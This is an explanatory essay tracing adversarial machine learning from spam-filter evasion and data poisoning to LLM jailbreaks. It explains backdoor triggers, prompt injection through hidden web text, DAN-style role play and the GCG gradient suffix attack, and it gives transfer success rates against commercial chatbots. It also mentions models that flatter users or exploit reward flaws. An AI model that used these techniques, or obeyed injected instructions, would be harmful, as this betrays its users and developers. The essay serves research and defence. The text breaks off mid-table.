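# What the adversarial machine learning security tradition taught and missed about LLM alignment

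## What do adversarial machine learning and alignment each study?

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against them. Alignment research studies how to make an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its developers intend. Adversarial machine learning grew out of computer security. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field's earliest work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a filter. Alignment research began from the worry that a capable system might pursue something its makers never wanted, even if nobody attacked it.

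Since 2022 both fields have increasingly studied large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and some users try to get around the refusals.

The two fields still do not cover the same failures. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, leaves out flaws that cause failures when no adversary is present, such as plain inaccuracy. Alignment researchers have no reason to exclude such failures. A model that flatters its users, or that scores well in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, has gone wrong even though no one attacked it.

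### Classifiers, losses and gradients

Most of the older attacks targeted classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. A simple spam filter gives each word in its vocabulary a numerical weight. Suppose "winner" has a weight of +3, "free" has +2 and "regards" has −2, and the filter flags any message whose word weights add up to more than 2. A message containing "free" and "winner" scores 5 and goes to the junk folder.

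A training program sets those weights. The developer gives it emails with the correct labels and a loss function, a formula that turns the filter's errors on those emails into one number, which is larger when the errors are worse. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this many times. Neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units, are trained in much the same way but have far more weights.

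Training changes a model's weights to lower its loss on fixed examples. An attacker can use the same gradient method to raise the loss, by keeping the weights fixed and changing the input. This works well on images, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. It is harder on text, because there is nothing halfway between one word and another. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why automated attacks on language models lag behind those on image classifiers.

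### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as using billions or trillions of examples and running for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

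The result is a base model, which continues text but is not yet a good assistant. As Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, internet text contains few pairs of instructions and answers, so a base model often fails to follow instructions. It also reproduces the profanity and prejudice in its training data.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Vassilev and colleagues describe the steps for InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI. First, people write ideal answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Next, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, the main model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the main model's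 weights to raise the scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because human judgement is expensive, some developers have other AI models do part of the comparing. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of misbehaving AI agents, attributes this practice to shortages of human labour.

Refusals come from the same process. If the judges prefer a polite refusal over bomb-making instructions, refusing raises the score. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how simple the training signal can be. The model gains a fixed reward for refusing a prompt labeled "harmful" and loses the same amount for refusing a harmless one. A program detects refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply". A separate reward for helpful answers to harmless prompts keeps the model useful. The method produced a large improvement in fewer than 200 training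 steps.

So a refusal is a learned tendency, stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry. Developers can also add separate safeguards around the model, such as filters that block harmful inputs or outputs.

### Five kinds of attack

Evasion means changing an input so that an already trained model gets it wrong. To beat the filter above, a spammer misspells "winner", so the filter has no weight for it, and signs off with "regards". The score drops from 5 to 0. Biggio and Roli say that spammers used both tricks, misspelling "bad" words and adding "good" ones. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model err. In most image research, it is a slightly altered copy of a normal picture.

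Poisoning attacks happen earlier, by corrupting the training data. Vassilev and colleagues report that around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter, which kept updating itself on incoming mail. If the filter had learned from enough of them, it would have classified later spam as normal mail.

A backdoor is misbehaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. One way to plant it is poisoning, which means tampering with the training data. For example, an attacker might add dog photographs to a training set, each with a small white square in the corner and the label "cat". The trained classifier may then recognise dogs correctly when the square is absent but label them as cats when it is present. Tests that never include the square will not reveal the backdoor.

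A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a developer might train an AI homework tutor never to write a whole essay, but a pupil could get it to write one by claiming to be a teacher who needs a sample answer.

In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model acts against its user. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise teapot reviews, and one of the review pages contains invisible text telling AI systems to recommend a particular brand. This works because the user's instructions and the web page reach the model through the same channel, as text. (Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection and use "prompt injection" more broadly, to include some things a user types.) The user is the victim here, whereas in the jailbreak example the user was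 the pupil attacking the tutor's developer.

### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

Security researchers try to write a threat model, a description of the attacker they are defending against, before they judge a defence. Biggio and Roli divide a threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The table applies their scheme to a spam filter and to a chatbot attacked by its own user.

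| | Spam filter | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get an advertisement into the inbox | Get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse |
| Knowledge | Anything from "did my email arrive?" to every weight in the filter | Usually the model's replies and nothing else; every weight, if the developer has released the model for download |
| Capability | Reword the message, so long as it still advertises the product | Type anything at all, for as many turns as the service allows |

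An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box access, which means knowing a model's internals completely, to black-box access, which means only being able to send inputs and see outputs. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows what the system is for, and so has some idea of what it responds to. Researchers assume white-box access, though it can seem unrealistically generous, because it gives the harshest test. A defence that holds against someone who knows everything about the model should also hold against someone who knows less.

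Success is harder to check for some goals in the goal row than for others. It is easy to tell whether a spammer's message reached the inbox, but somebody has to decide whether a chatbot's answer was really harmful, and Rando and colleagues observe that "harmful" has no formal definition.

The attacker's capability is also hard to define for a chatbot. Image researchers usually allow only a bounded perturbation, a change whose size stays below a fixed limit, because if an attacker could repaint a cat as a dog, "dog" would be the correct answer. A chatbot has no such natural limit. Its developer wants no input to produce harmful output, so every input counts as a possible attack.

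### Three senses of "alignment"

The meaning of "alignment" also varies between domains and over time, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns. Three senses matter where alignment and adversarial machine learning meet, and arguments between the two fields often go wrong because people shift from one sense to another.

Alignment in its narrowest sense means refusing harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues write this as a rule, which assumes that someone has already sorted all prompts into a harmful set and a benign set. Under the rule, a well-aligned model refuses every harmful prompt and gives a helpful answer to every benign one.

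In a broader sense, alignment means that a model follows its developer's intent in everything it does. Carlini and colleagues start from this sense when they write of models tuned to "align with the goals of their creators", though they then describe those goals as being "helpful and harmless". In this broader sense, refusal is one of many intended behaviours. A chatbot that declines every dangerous request but invents its references, or praises a hopeless business plan, is aligned in the narrow sense but not in the broader one.

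The remaining sense of alignment requires that a system have no aims that conflict with its developer's. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop training from human feedback, defined an aligned AI as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". His usual example of a misaligned system is one that wants a great many paperclips in the long run, while people want to flourish. Behaviour alone does not settle whether a system is aligned in this sense, because a system with a conflicting aim could behave well for as long as that served it, and a system that is trying to help can behave badly because it misunderstands what people want. It is also unclear what "trying" means for a computer program, which makes this the hardest of the senses to test.

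When the homework tutor writes the pupil's essay, it breaks the refusal rule and does something its developer did not intend. Yet it may have no conflicting aim, since it believed a false story and tried to be useful. Conversely, a model could refuse every harmful prompt in a test and still have some other aim that none of those prompts would reveal. A count of successful jailbreaks therefore gives direct evidence about refusal but little about aims.

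Most jailbreak research concerns refusal. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, reports that most existing work treats refusal as the desired result of alignment, and that various benchmarks use it to measure a model's "safety". The motivation for such work can be quite different. Carlini and colleagues, for example, cite the view that a sufficiently advanced misaligned model could threaten humanity's existence, in which case even one successful attack would be devastating. Their experiments check whether a model's output contains a word from a list of toxic words. They openly acknowledge that this test is crude, but it is far removed from the threat they cite, and a gap that large is typical of such work.

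### Average case and worst case

A developer can measure a model's average-case behaviour by sampling ordinary inputs and counting the failures. Worst-case robustness means good behaviour on the most damaging input that the threat model permits. If p(x) is the probability that the model fails on input x, the average-case risk is the mean of p(x) over the inputs that people actually send, and the worst-case risk is the largest p(x) over all the inputs that an attacker could send. The average-case risk can be tiny even when the worst-case risk is 1, because the model may always fail on an input that people rarely send.

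Even without an attacker, a model that rarely fails is likely to fail at least once over enough attempts. Suppose a model fails with probability 1 in 1,000 on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one failure in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A developer who tried 100 prompts before release would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure.

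Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general version of this calculation. Each query has its own probability of failure, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They note that typical test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day.

An average failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could describe two very different situations for an attacker. If every input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each try, the attacker can resend the same prompt but will need an average of a thousand tries for each success. If one input in a thousand always fails and the others never do, the attacker only has to find a failing input once. They can then reuse it and share it with others, and it will work every time.

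Real models seem to lie between these extremes. When Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to each query, they found that many apparently useless jailbreaks worked occasionally, and that the few queries with the highest failure probabilities often accounted for much of the risk. This pattern was regular enough that they could use 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, these forecasts only cover the worst query in a random sample. The adversaries in those experiments did not adjust their prompts to the model's replies, and one who did could search outside the sample.

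Carlini and colleagues give two reasons to search for the worst case. One is that real attackers exist. The other applies even when nobody expects an attack. A carmaker, for example, may want to know the worst its self-driving car could do. In both cases, a search that finds something is much more informative than one that finds nothing. The same researchers built test cases that they knew had a successful adversarial input, but the best text attacks of 2023 failed to find it.

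## How did machine learning security become a field, and how did it define an attack?

Research on inputs that defeat learned models began with spam filters, because spammers were already searching for such inputs. Whenever filter designers blocked one trick, such as adding innocent words, spammers moved on to another. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) argued in *Adversarial Classification* that standard learning methods could not represent this situation. Those methods assume that the classifier doesn't affect the data it will receive, but spammers rewrite their messages in response to the filter.

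### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which a spammer and a filter designer each make one move. The spammer loses one point for each word added to a spam message and gains 20 if it gets through, so adding more than about 20 words isn't worthwhile. The designer gains one point for each correct decision and loses one for each missed spam. Blocking a legitimate email loses the designer 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the experiment. Each player knows the other's gains and losses, and the spammer also knows the filter's weights.

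The spammer's best move is then to find the cheapest set of words that brings the message's score under the filter's threshold, or to give up if that set costs too much. The designer can use the same calculation in reverse. For each incoming email, an "adversary-aware" filter computes which spam messages an ideal spammer would have disguised as that email, and counts their probability as evidence that it is spam.

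The researchers tested both filters on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam and 2,412 legitimate. With the smallest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when the spammer did nothing and all 481 once the spammer added words. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 of the altered messages, but the simulated spammer had prepared them for the ordinary filter and did not know that the designer had replaced it. In a longer game, where both players kept responding, the adversary-aware filter did better than the ordinary one in every round, but the game never reached a stable outcome. Words that the spammer added in one round became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped those words, and a round later the filter treated them as signs of legitimate mail again.

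Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real spammers rarely know a filter's weights. Their attacker has only a test account, which he uses to check whether the filter blocks a message. He starts with an ordinary email that gets through and compares it with the spam he wants to send. He removes the differences one at a time, keeping each edit that still gets past the filter, and also tries replacing two differences with one. He stops when no further step works. Lowd and Meek proved that, against a filter that adds up word weights, the final message differs from the intended spam by at most twice the minimum number of words needed to get past the filter.

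They tested it on two filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Keeping the weights secret slowed attackers down but did not prevent attacks. The median attack changed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list. The median number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, excluding the runs (16% against one filter, 28% against the other) in which the attacker never found a first useful word. Lowd and Meek had designed the procedure to be easy to analyse rather than to minimise queries. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they used knowledge of email to cut the number of queries substantially.

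### Sorting attacks by type

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) widened the question to any learning system used for security. Its main example was an intrusion detector, a program that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm when it sees anything else. The paper sorted attacks along three axes, and later researchers largely kept this scheme.

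One axis is the attacker's influence. A causative attack poisons the training data, while an exploratory attack evades the trained model or probes it for information.

Another axis is the kind of security violation. In an integrity violation, something harmful gets through. In an availability violation, the system makes so many mistakes, often by blocking harmless things, that people can no longer use it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011; not the later NIST catalogue of the same title) added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the model. The table applies these two axes to a spam filter, mostly with examples from *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010).

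| | Causative | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Send harmless emails that contain the words of a planned advertisement, so that the filter learns to accept them | Disguise the advertisement's wording |
| Availability | Send spam full of everyday words, so that the retrained filter blocks normal mail | Flood an inbox with unwanted replies |
| Privacy | No example in Biggio and Roli's version of the chart | Use the filter's verdicts to infer what was in its training mail |

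The causative integrity attack is the least obvious of these. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which reads like friendly advice. A filter that only checks which words are present treats the two messages the same, so if it learns to accept the advice, it will accept the advertisement. Attacks on training data can also succeed when the attacker controls little of it. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that controlling 1% of a real filter's training messages was enough to make it useless.

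The remaining axis is specificity. A targeted attack concerns one input or a few, as when a merchant wants a filter to block a particular message from a rival. An indiscriminate attack succeeds if any of a large class of inputs is misclassified. The term "targeted" later became confusing because many image researchers use it for an attack that forces a particular wrong label, such as "cup" for a picture of a detergent bottle. Biggio and Roli call that attack error-specific, and they call one that succeeds with any wrong label error-generic.

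Biggio and Roli also divide the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. A white-box attacker knows all four. A grey-box attacker, who falls between white-box and black-box, typically knows the features and the type of algorithm but not the data or the weights. This attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model and find inputs that fool it. Those inputs often fool the real model too, which researchers call transfer.

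### Image spam and the two arms races

A taxonomy can help a designer anticipate attacks, and the history of image spam shows what happens without anticipation. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers began putting their text inside images in 2005, where text filters could not read it, and large volumes followed in 2006 and 2007. Defenders stored fingerprints of known spam images and used software to extract text from images. Spammers then added random specks and lines, making the images resemble the distorted lettering that websites use to block spammers' programs. Defenders next trained classifiers on the images' visual texture. Image spam then declined, but spammers kept inventing other tricks.

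Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call this a reactive arms race, because each side waits for the other to move. They recommend a proactive one, in which the designer simulates likely attacks and fixes the weaknesses they reveal before releasing the system. A designer of text filters in 2004 could have asked what a spammer would do if the filter read every word correctly, and might have anticipated spam that put its text in images. They claim that this approach makes each round of the race last longer, because attackers need more time and skill to find the next weakness, but they don't promise that it ends the race.

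### Following the gradient

Simulating an attack is easy when the model is a list of word weights, since the attacker can change the words with the largest weights. For a while, researchers hoped that nonlinear models, whose scores are not simple sums, would resist evasion. Biggio and Roli recount a test from 2013 by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, who had built a detector for malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear version of the detector. Šrndić and Laskov had no mathematical explanation, but suspected that the model's complicated transformation of its inputs was too hard to invert.

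Biggio, Roli and their co-workers suspected the attack instead. It suited linear classifiers, and nobody had tried one that suited this model. An attacker does not need to invert the transformation, because the gradient of the model's score already shows how to change each feature. In 2013 they published a method that follows the gradient step by step. If f(x) is the model's score for "malicious" on a file x, the attacker looks for an altered file x′ that solves

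minimise f(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max,

where d measures how much the file has changed and d_max is the attacker's budget. Further constraints keep the file working. For instance, the attacker may be able to add content to a file but not remove any. The method beat both nonlinear classifiers and neural networks, and attacks prepared on a substitute model transferred. Šrndić and Laskov then used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

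The episode is a good reason to distrust low attack success rates. The 0.025% figure was accurate, but it measured the weakness of one attack. Several later defences against adversarial examples failed for the same reason.

### The image results and a dispute over priority

At the end of 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reached a similar method from a different starting point. They were not studying security. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what image-recognition networks had learned, and so looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. They expected to see visible changes to the object or its background. The changes turned out to be almost imperceptible. In symbols, they searched for

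the smallest r such that f(x + r) ≠ f(x),

where x is the picture, r is the change and f is now the label that the network assigns. They called the results adversarial examples.

Research on images soon far exceeded research on spam and malware. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, find this odd, since malware classifiers face real adversaries and image classifiers face few. Part of their explanation is that images are easier to experiment on. A researcher can change any pixel and still have a valid picture, but changing one byte of a program may crash it, and replacing an instruction to write a file with one to read a file changes what the program does. Images also come in a fixed size, while programs range from kilobytes to gigabytes.

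Biggio and Roli complain that the new researchers took 2014 as the start of the field and rediscovered much of what was already known. They point to a 2007 workshop on learning in adversarial environments and to an annual workshop on AI and security that had reached its tenth edition by 2017. They list substitute models and repeated gradient steps among the rediscoveries. Biggio had an interest in making this complaint because he had led some of the overlooked work. But Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, agree that papers on deep networks left out the earlier literature, including a taxonomy whose categories already covered their attacks.

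The complaint matters beyond credit because the two groups had defined an attack differently. Szegedy and colleagues asked how small a change could be and still cause an error, which is a sensible way to measure a network's sensitivity. A security researcher limits how much the attacker can change the input and asks how much damage he can do within that limit. Biggio and Roli argue that a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works, and will go up to the limit to make the model confidently wrong. This also makes the attack more likely to transfer to other models. They consider the belief that adversarial examples must be minimal to be the main misconception about evasion.

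Later image research combined the two ideas. It gave the attacker a budget, but usually one small enough for people not to notice the change. (Whether that limit corresponds to anything a real attacker cares about is a separate dispute.) In the usual notation, the attacker picks the change δ that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the model's weights, y is the correct label, L is the loss and ε is the budget. The bars around δ denote its size, and researchers measure size in several ways. Serban and colleagues describe the three most common. L0 counts how many pixels change. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two pictures. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. If an attacker changes each of 10,000 pixel values by 0.01, the L0 size is 10,000, the L2 size is 1 and the L∞ size is 0.01, so the same change can look huge or tiny.

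### Why tiny changes add up

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that such small changes work because models have so many inputs. For example, suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of 10,000 features by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. An attacker raises each feature with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each of the others by the same amount. Each change raises the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and together they raise it by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

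If the changes are random instead, with each feature equally likely to go up or down by 0.01, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. The attacker's change is no larger than the random one on any feature, but it has a hundred times the effect. With 100 features the shifts would be 0.1 and 0.01, a factor of ten, so the attacker's advantage grows with the number of features. A classifier can cope well with a noisy camera and still be easy to attack, because random noise almost never lines up with the weights.

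A neural network is not linear, but over a small enough region it behaves roughly as if it were, with the gradient in place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a very fast attack, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L with respect to x).

Biggio and Roli attribute more of the problem to how deep networks transform their inputs before classifying them. Two pictures with nearly identical pixels can have very different internal representations. They describe an experiment with the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot that had learned to recognise 28 kinds of object. As a defence, the researchers had the system reject any picture whose internal representation was far from those of all the training examples. This helped only against small changes. When larger changes were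 allowed, an altered picture of a detergent bottle had an internal representation that matched those of cups, although it still looked nothing like a cup. The two explanations are compatible, since a long series of nearly linear steps can greatly amplify a small change.

### Training against the worst case

An obvious defence is to train on the attacks. Dalvi and colleagues had already fitted their filter to simulated attacks in 2004, and the image researchers revived the idea as adversarial training. Aleksander Madry and colleagues (2018) gave it what became its standard form:

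choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

This is a min-max problem, with one optimisation inside another. The inner part is the attacker's problem from above. For each training picture, the program takes several gradient steps that raise the loss, and after each step it pulls the picture back inside the budget. The outer part is ordinary training on the altered pictures, in which the program adjusts the weights to lower the loss. With ten attack steps per picture, each training step takes roughly eleven times as long as usual.

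For a linear model, the inner problem can be solved without a search. In the example with 10,000 features, the worst change always moves the score by 10, which is ε multiplied by the sum of the weights' sizes. Training against that attacker is therefore ordinary training with an extra safety margin of 10 points, and shrinking the weights reduces the required margin. Biggio and Roli cite a proof that, for one family of linear classifiers, defending against a bounded attacker is equivalent to penalizing large weights, which statisticians already did for other reasons.

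But the right penalty depends on the attacker. A spammer who can change only a few words will pick the ones with the largest weights, so before 2010 several researchers defended filters by spreading the weight evenly over many words. Spreading the weight evenly gives no protection against an attacker who can change every feature slightly. All the weights in the example have the same size, and the score still moves by 10.

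Adversarial training of a neural network has a further weakness, which is that the inner search may miss the worst change, so good results show only that this particular search failed. Certified defences aim for a proof instead. One of the most widely used is randomised smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. A small change to the original picture barely alters the collection of noisy copies, so it cannot alter the vote by much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets at least a share p of the votes, no change with an L2 size below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can overturn the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, on pixel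 values from 0 to 1, the limit is about 1.16. The defender estimates p from a sample, so there is a small chance of error, which the defender can set in advance. The guarantee covers every attack within the limit, including those that nobody has thought of, but the limit is small. Spread over the 150,000 or so numbers in a typical colour test picture, a change of 1.16 comes to about 0.003 each, less than one step on a 256-step brightness scale. The proof does not cover larger changes, such as rotating the picture.

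### Habits that the field handed on

By about 2018 the field had few dependable defences, but it had a settled way of judging them. Researchers were expected to start with a threat model, and Barreno and colleagues (2010) also ask for a security goal, which specifies what must not happen. Together these let others check a claim of robustness. A single attack can refute the claim that a classifier's accuracy falls by no more than five points when every pixel changes by up to 0.01, whereas "this classifier is robust" is too vague to refute. Biggio and Roli recommend repeating the test with larger and larger attack budgets and plotting the results, because the classifier that is more accurate without an attack may be the first to fail as the budget grows. They also concede that real attackers are not bound by the threat model and may have goals the designer never specified, so they suggest checking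 threat models against real attacks.

Researchers also learned to assume that the attacker knows the design. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held in the nineteenth century that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has captured the machine and lacks only the key. Huang and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They expect designers to treat the learning algorithm as public and to think hard before relying on the secrecy of the features. They allow more secrecy for the training data, since other measures may protect it. The analogy is imperfect, though. A cipher's owner can replace its key in seconds, and knowing one key doesn't help an attacker guess another. Keeping a trained model's weights secret offers less protection, because an attacker can often train a substitute on similar data and find attacks that also work on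 the original.

The last habit was to judge a system by the worst that a permitted attacker could do to it. After the PDF episode, Biggio and Roli insisted that resistance to an attack designed for some other system is no evidence of resistance to a stronger one, and that researchers should compare systems under the same worst-case assumptions. Barreno and colleagues preferred to overestimate the attacker when in doubt. An attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can rebuild the classifier exactly, but Huang and colleagues warned that considering only this attacker may be far too pessimistic. They wanted researchers to measure how much each piece of knowledge helps the attacker. In their study of a network monitor, they compared an attacker who knew nothing about the traffic, one who could see a single link, and one who could see every link and all future traffic. They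 acknowledged that nobody could have that much information, but included the case to find out how bad the damage could get.

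## How did its ideas and researchers move to jailbreaks and refusals?

Researchers attacked text models well before today's chatbots existed. In 2017, a method called HotFlip used gradients to choose which part of a document to change so that a classifier would mislabel the document. Two years later, Eric Wallace and colleagues found "universal triggers", short strings that caused errors when added to many different inputs. Some triggers made GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce toxic text, and triggers found on a small version also worked on a larger one.

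In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) ask why nobody had used such methods on chatbots sooner, and suspect that researchers were still thinking about classifiers. An attack on a classifier counts only if the altered text keeps its meaning, so a string of gibberish proves little there, but it is good enough for getting a harmful answer from a chatbot.

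In 2022 the AI developers Anthropic and DeepMind published work on red teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. DeepMind had one language model write test questions for another. Anthropic paid people to chat with its models and try to get harmful answers, then released the transcripts, which other researchers soon used in their own experiments.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its users began sharing jailbreaks. They had no access to the model's gradients and no written threat model. One popular prompt told the chatbot to play a character called DAN, and another claimed that the user was a researcher who needed examples of what a chatbot should never say. Visitors to jailbreakchat.com voted for their favourites. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested four of the site's top prompts. The best one got OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer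 24 of 32 harmful requests. It failed every time on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which had probably been trained against harmful role play.

In nearly all of this research, "alignment" means only refusal training. Zou and colleagues say so in a footnote, though they expect their results to hold for other aims.

### Weak attacks on text, strong attacks on images

Carlini and colleagues brought the two lines of work together in June 2023. They used two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, to add 30 tokens to a user's message, trying to make the model output a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. ARCA, the stronger attack, succeeded in up to 84% of trials on GPT-2 but in no more than 8% on Vicuna, an open chatbot with some safety training.

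Safety training may not be the reason for that result. They also found that ARCA succeeded only 2% of the time on a chat version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, when the extra tokens came before the question instead of after it. This version had no safety training, so something else must explain the low figure.

To find out whether the attacks were at fault, the researchers built test cases with known solutions. GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", whatever comes earlier. They tried up to a million earlier texts by brute force, until some produced a rare alternative such as a closing bracket. Then they ran each attack to see if it could find any text with the same effect. ARCA solved 11% of these test cases, and 31% with ten times as many tokens. The 8% figure for Vicuna, like the 0.025% figure for malicious PDF files ten years earlier, mostly measured how weak the attack was.

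Some chatbots could also read pictures by then, and the researchers had a much stronger attack for pictures, the gradient method that Madry and colleagues use in adversarial training. It succeeded every time on all four open models they tried. The language model receives a picture as lists of numbers, much like the lists that represent words. So some lists of numbers make the model produce harmful text, although those lists might not correspond to real words. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would also find harmful inputs in ordinary text.

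Some readers drew the opposite conclusion from the paper. *Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey from September 2023, cites it as evidence that aligned models can "effectively counter" many white-box attacks. By then, Zou and colleagues had confirmed the conjecture.

### How gradient search came to work on text

A language model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its embedding. If attackers could set those numbers freely, the attack would be what Zou and colleagues call "relatively trivial". But the resulting numbers usually match no token, and public chatbots accept only text. Attackers can't try every string either, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. They can use the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if one token replaced another, but that estimate is only reliable for small changes to the embedding, and swapping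 a token is a large one.

Zou and colleagues' method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses these estimates only to draw up a shortlist of swaps. It runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist, keeps the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked almost the same way but considered only one position in the string at a time. On a test that required the model to output an exact harmful sentence, considering all positions together raised the success rate from 25% to 88% on Vicuna and from 3% to 57% on Meta's Llama-2 chatbot.

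The choice of loss also helped. A harmful request has many possible answers, so GCG doesn't aim for a particular one. It only tries to make the reply begin by agreeing and restating the request, which means minimising

−log p(agreeable opening | request + suffix),

where the suffix is the string that the attack adds. Once a reply has begun that way, the model usually carries on. The same suffix can also work for many requests. After optimising one on 25 harmful requests, the researchers tried it on 100 new ones, and it worked on 98% of them with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2.

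They then tried suffixes made on open models against commercial chatbots, whose weights they could not see. The table shows the results for 388 harmful requests. A request counts as a success if any of several suffixes worked.

| Model | Request alone | With suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0% | 2.1% |
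| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 66.0% |

The GPT-3.5 figure probably overstates how well such attacks transfer in general. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it was a rough copy of GPT-3.5, and researchers working on image models already knew that attacks transfer best between a model and its copies. The Claude 2 figure may understate how well the attacks transfer, because Anthropic's website seemed to screen messages before they reached the model.

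These results are now dated. Zou and colleagues shared them with the companies before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. Newer models refuse plain harmful requests more reliably. But Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) catalogue 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences, and conclude that good refusal training still does not make a model robust to jailbreaks. Much of the research they cover now concerns agents, models that use tools and carry out tasks. When they tested defences on small open models, they found that attacks could compromise an agent's plans or memory even though its final answer looked safe.

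### Image defences, tried on text

Image researchers had three main kinds of defence: detecting attacks, cleaning up the input, and adversarial training. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested versions of all three against GCG. The detector was a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable. GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so the filter catches them easily. The first three rows of the table are for Vicuna and the last is for Alpaca, another open chatbot.

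| Defence | Attack success, before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 79% → 0% | Blocks roughly one ordinary prompt in ten |
| Another model paraphrases the prompt | 79% → 5%, the same as with no attack | Answer quality falls by about 10% |
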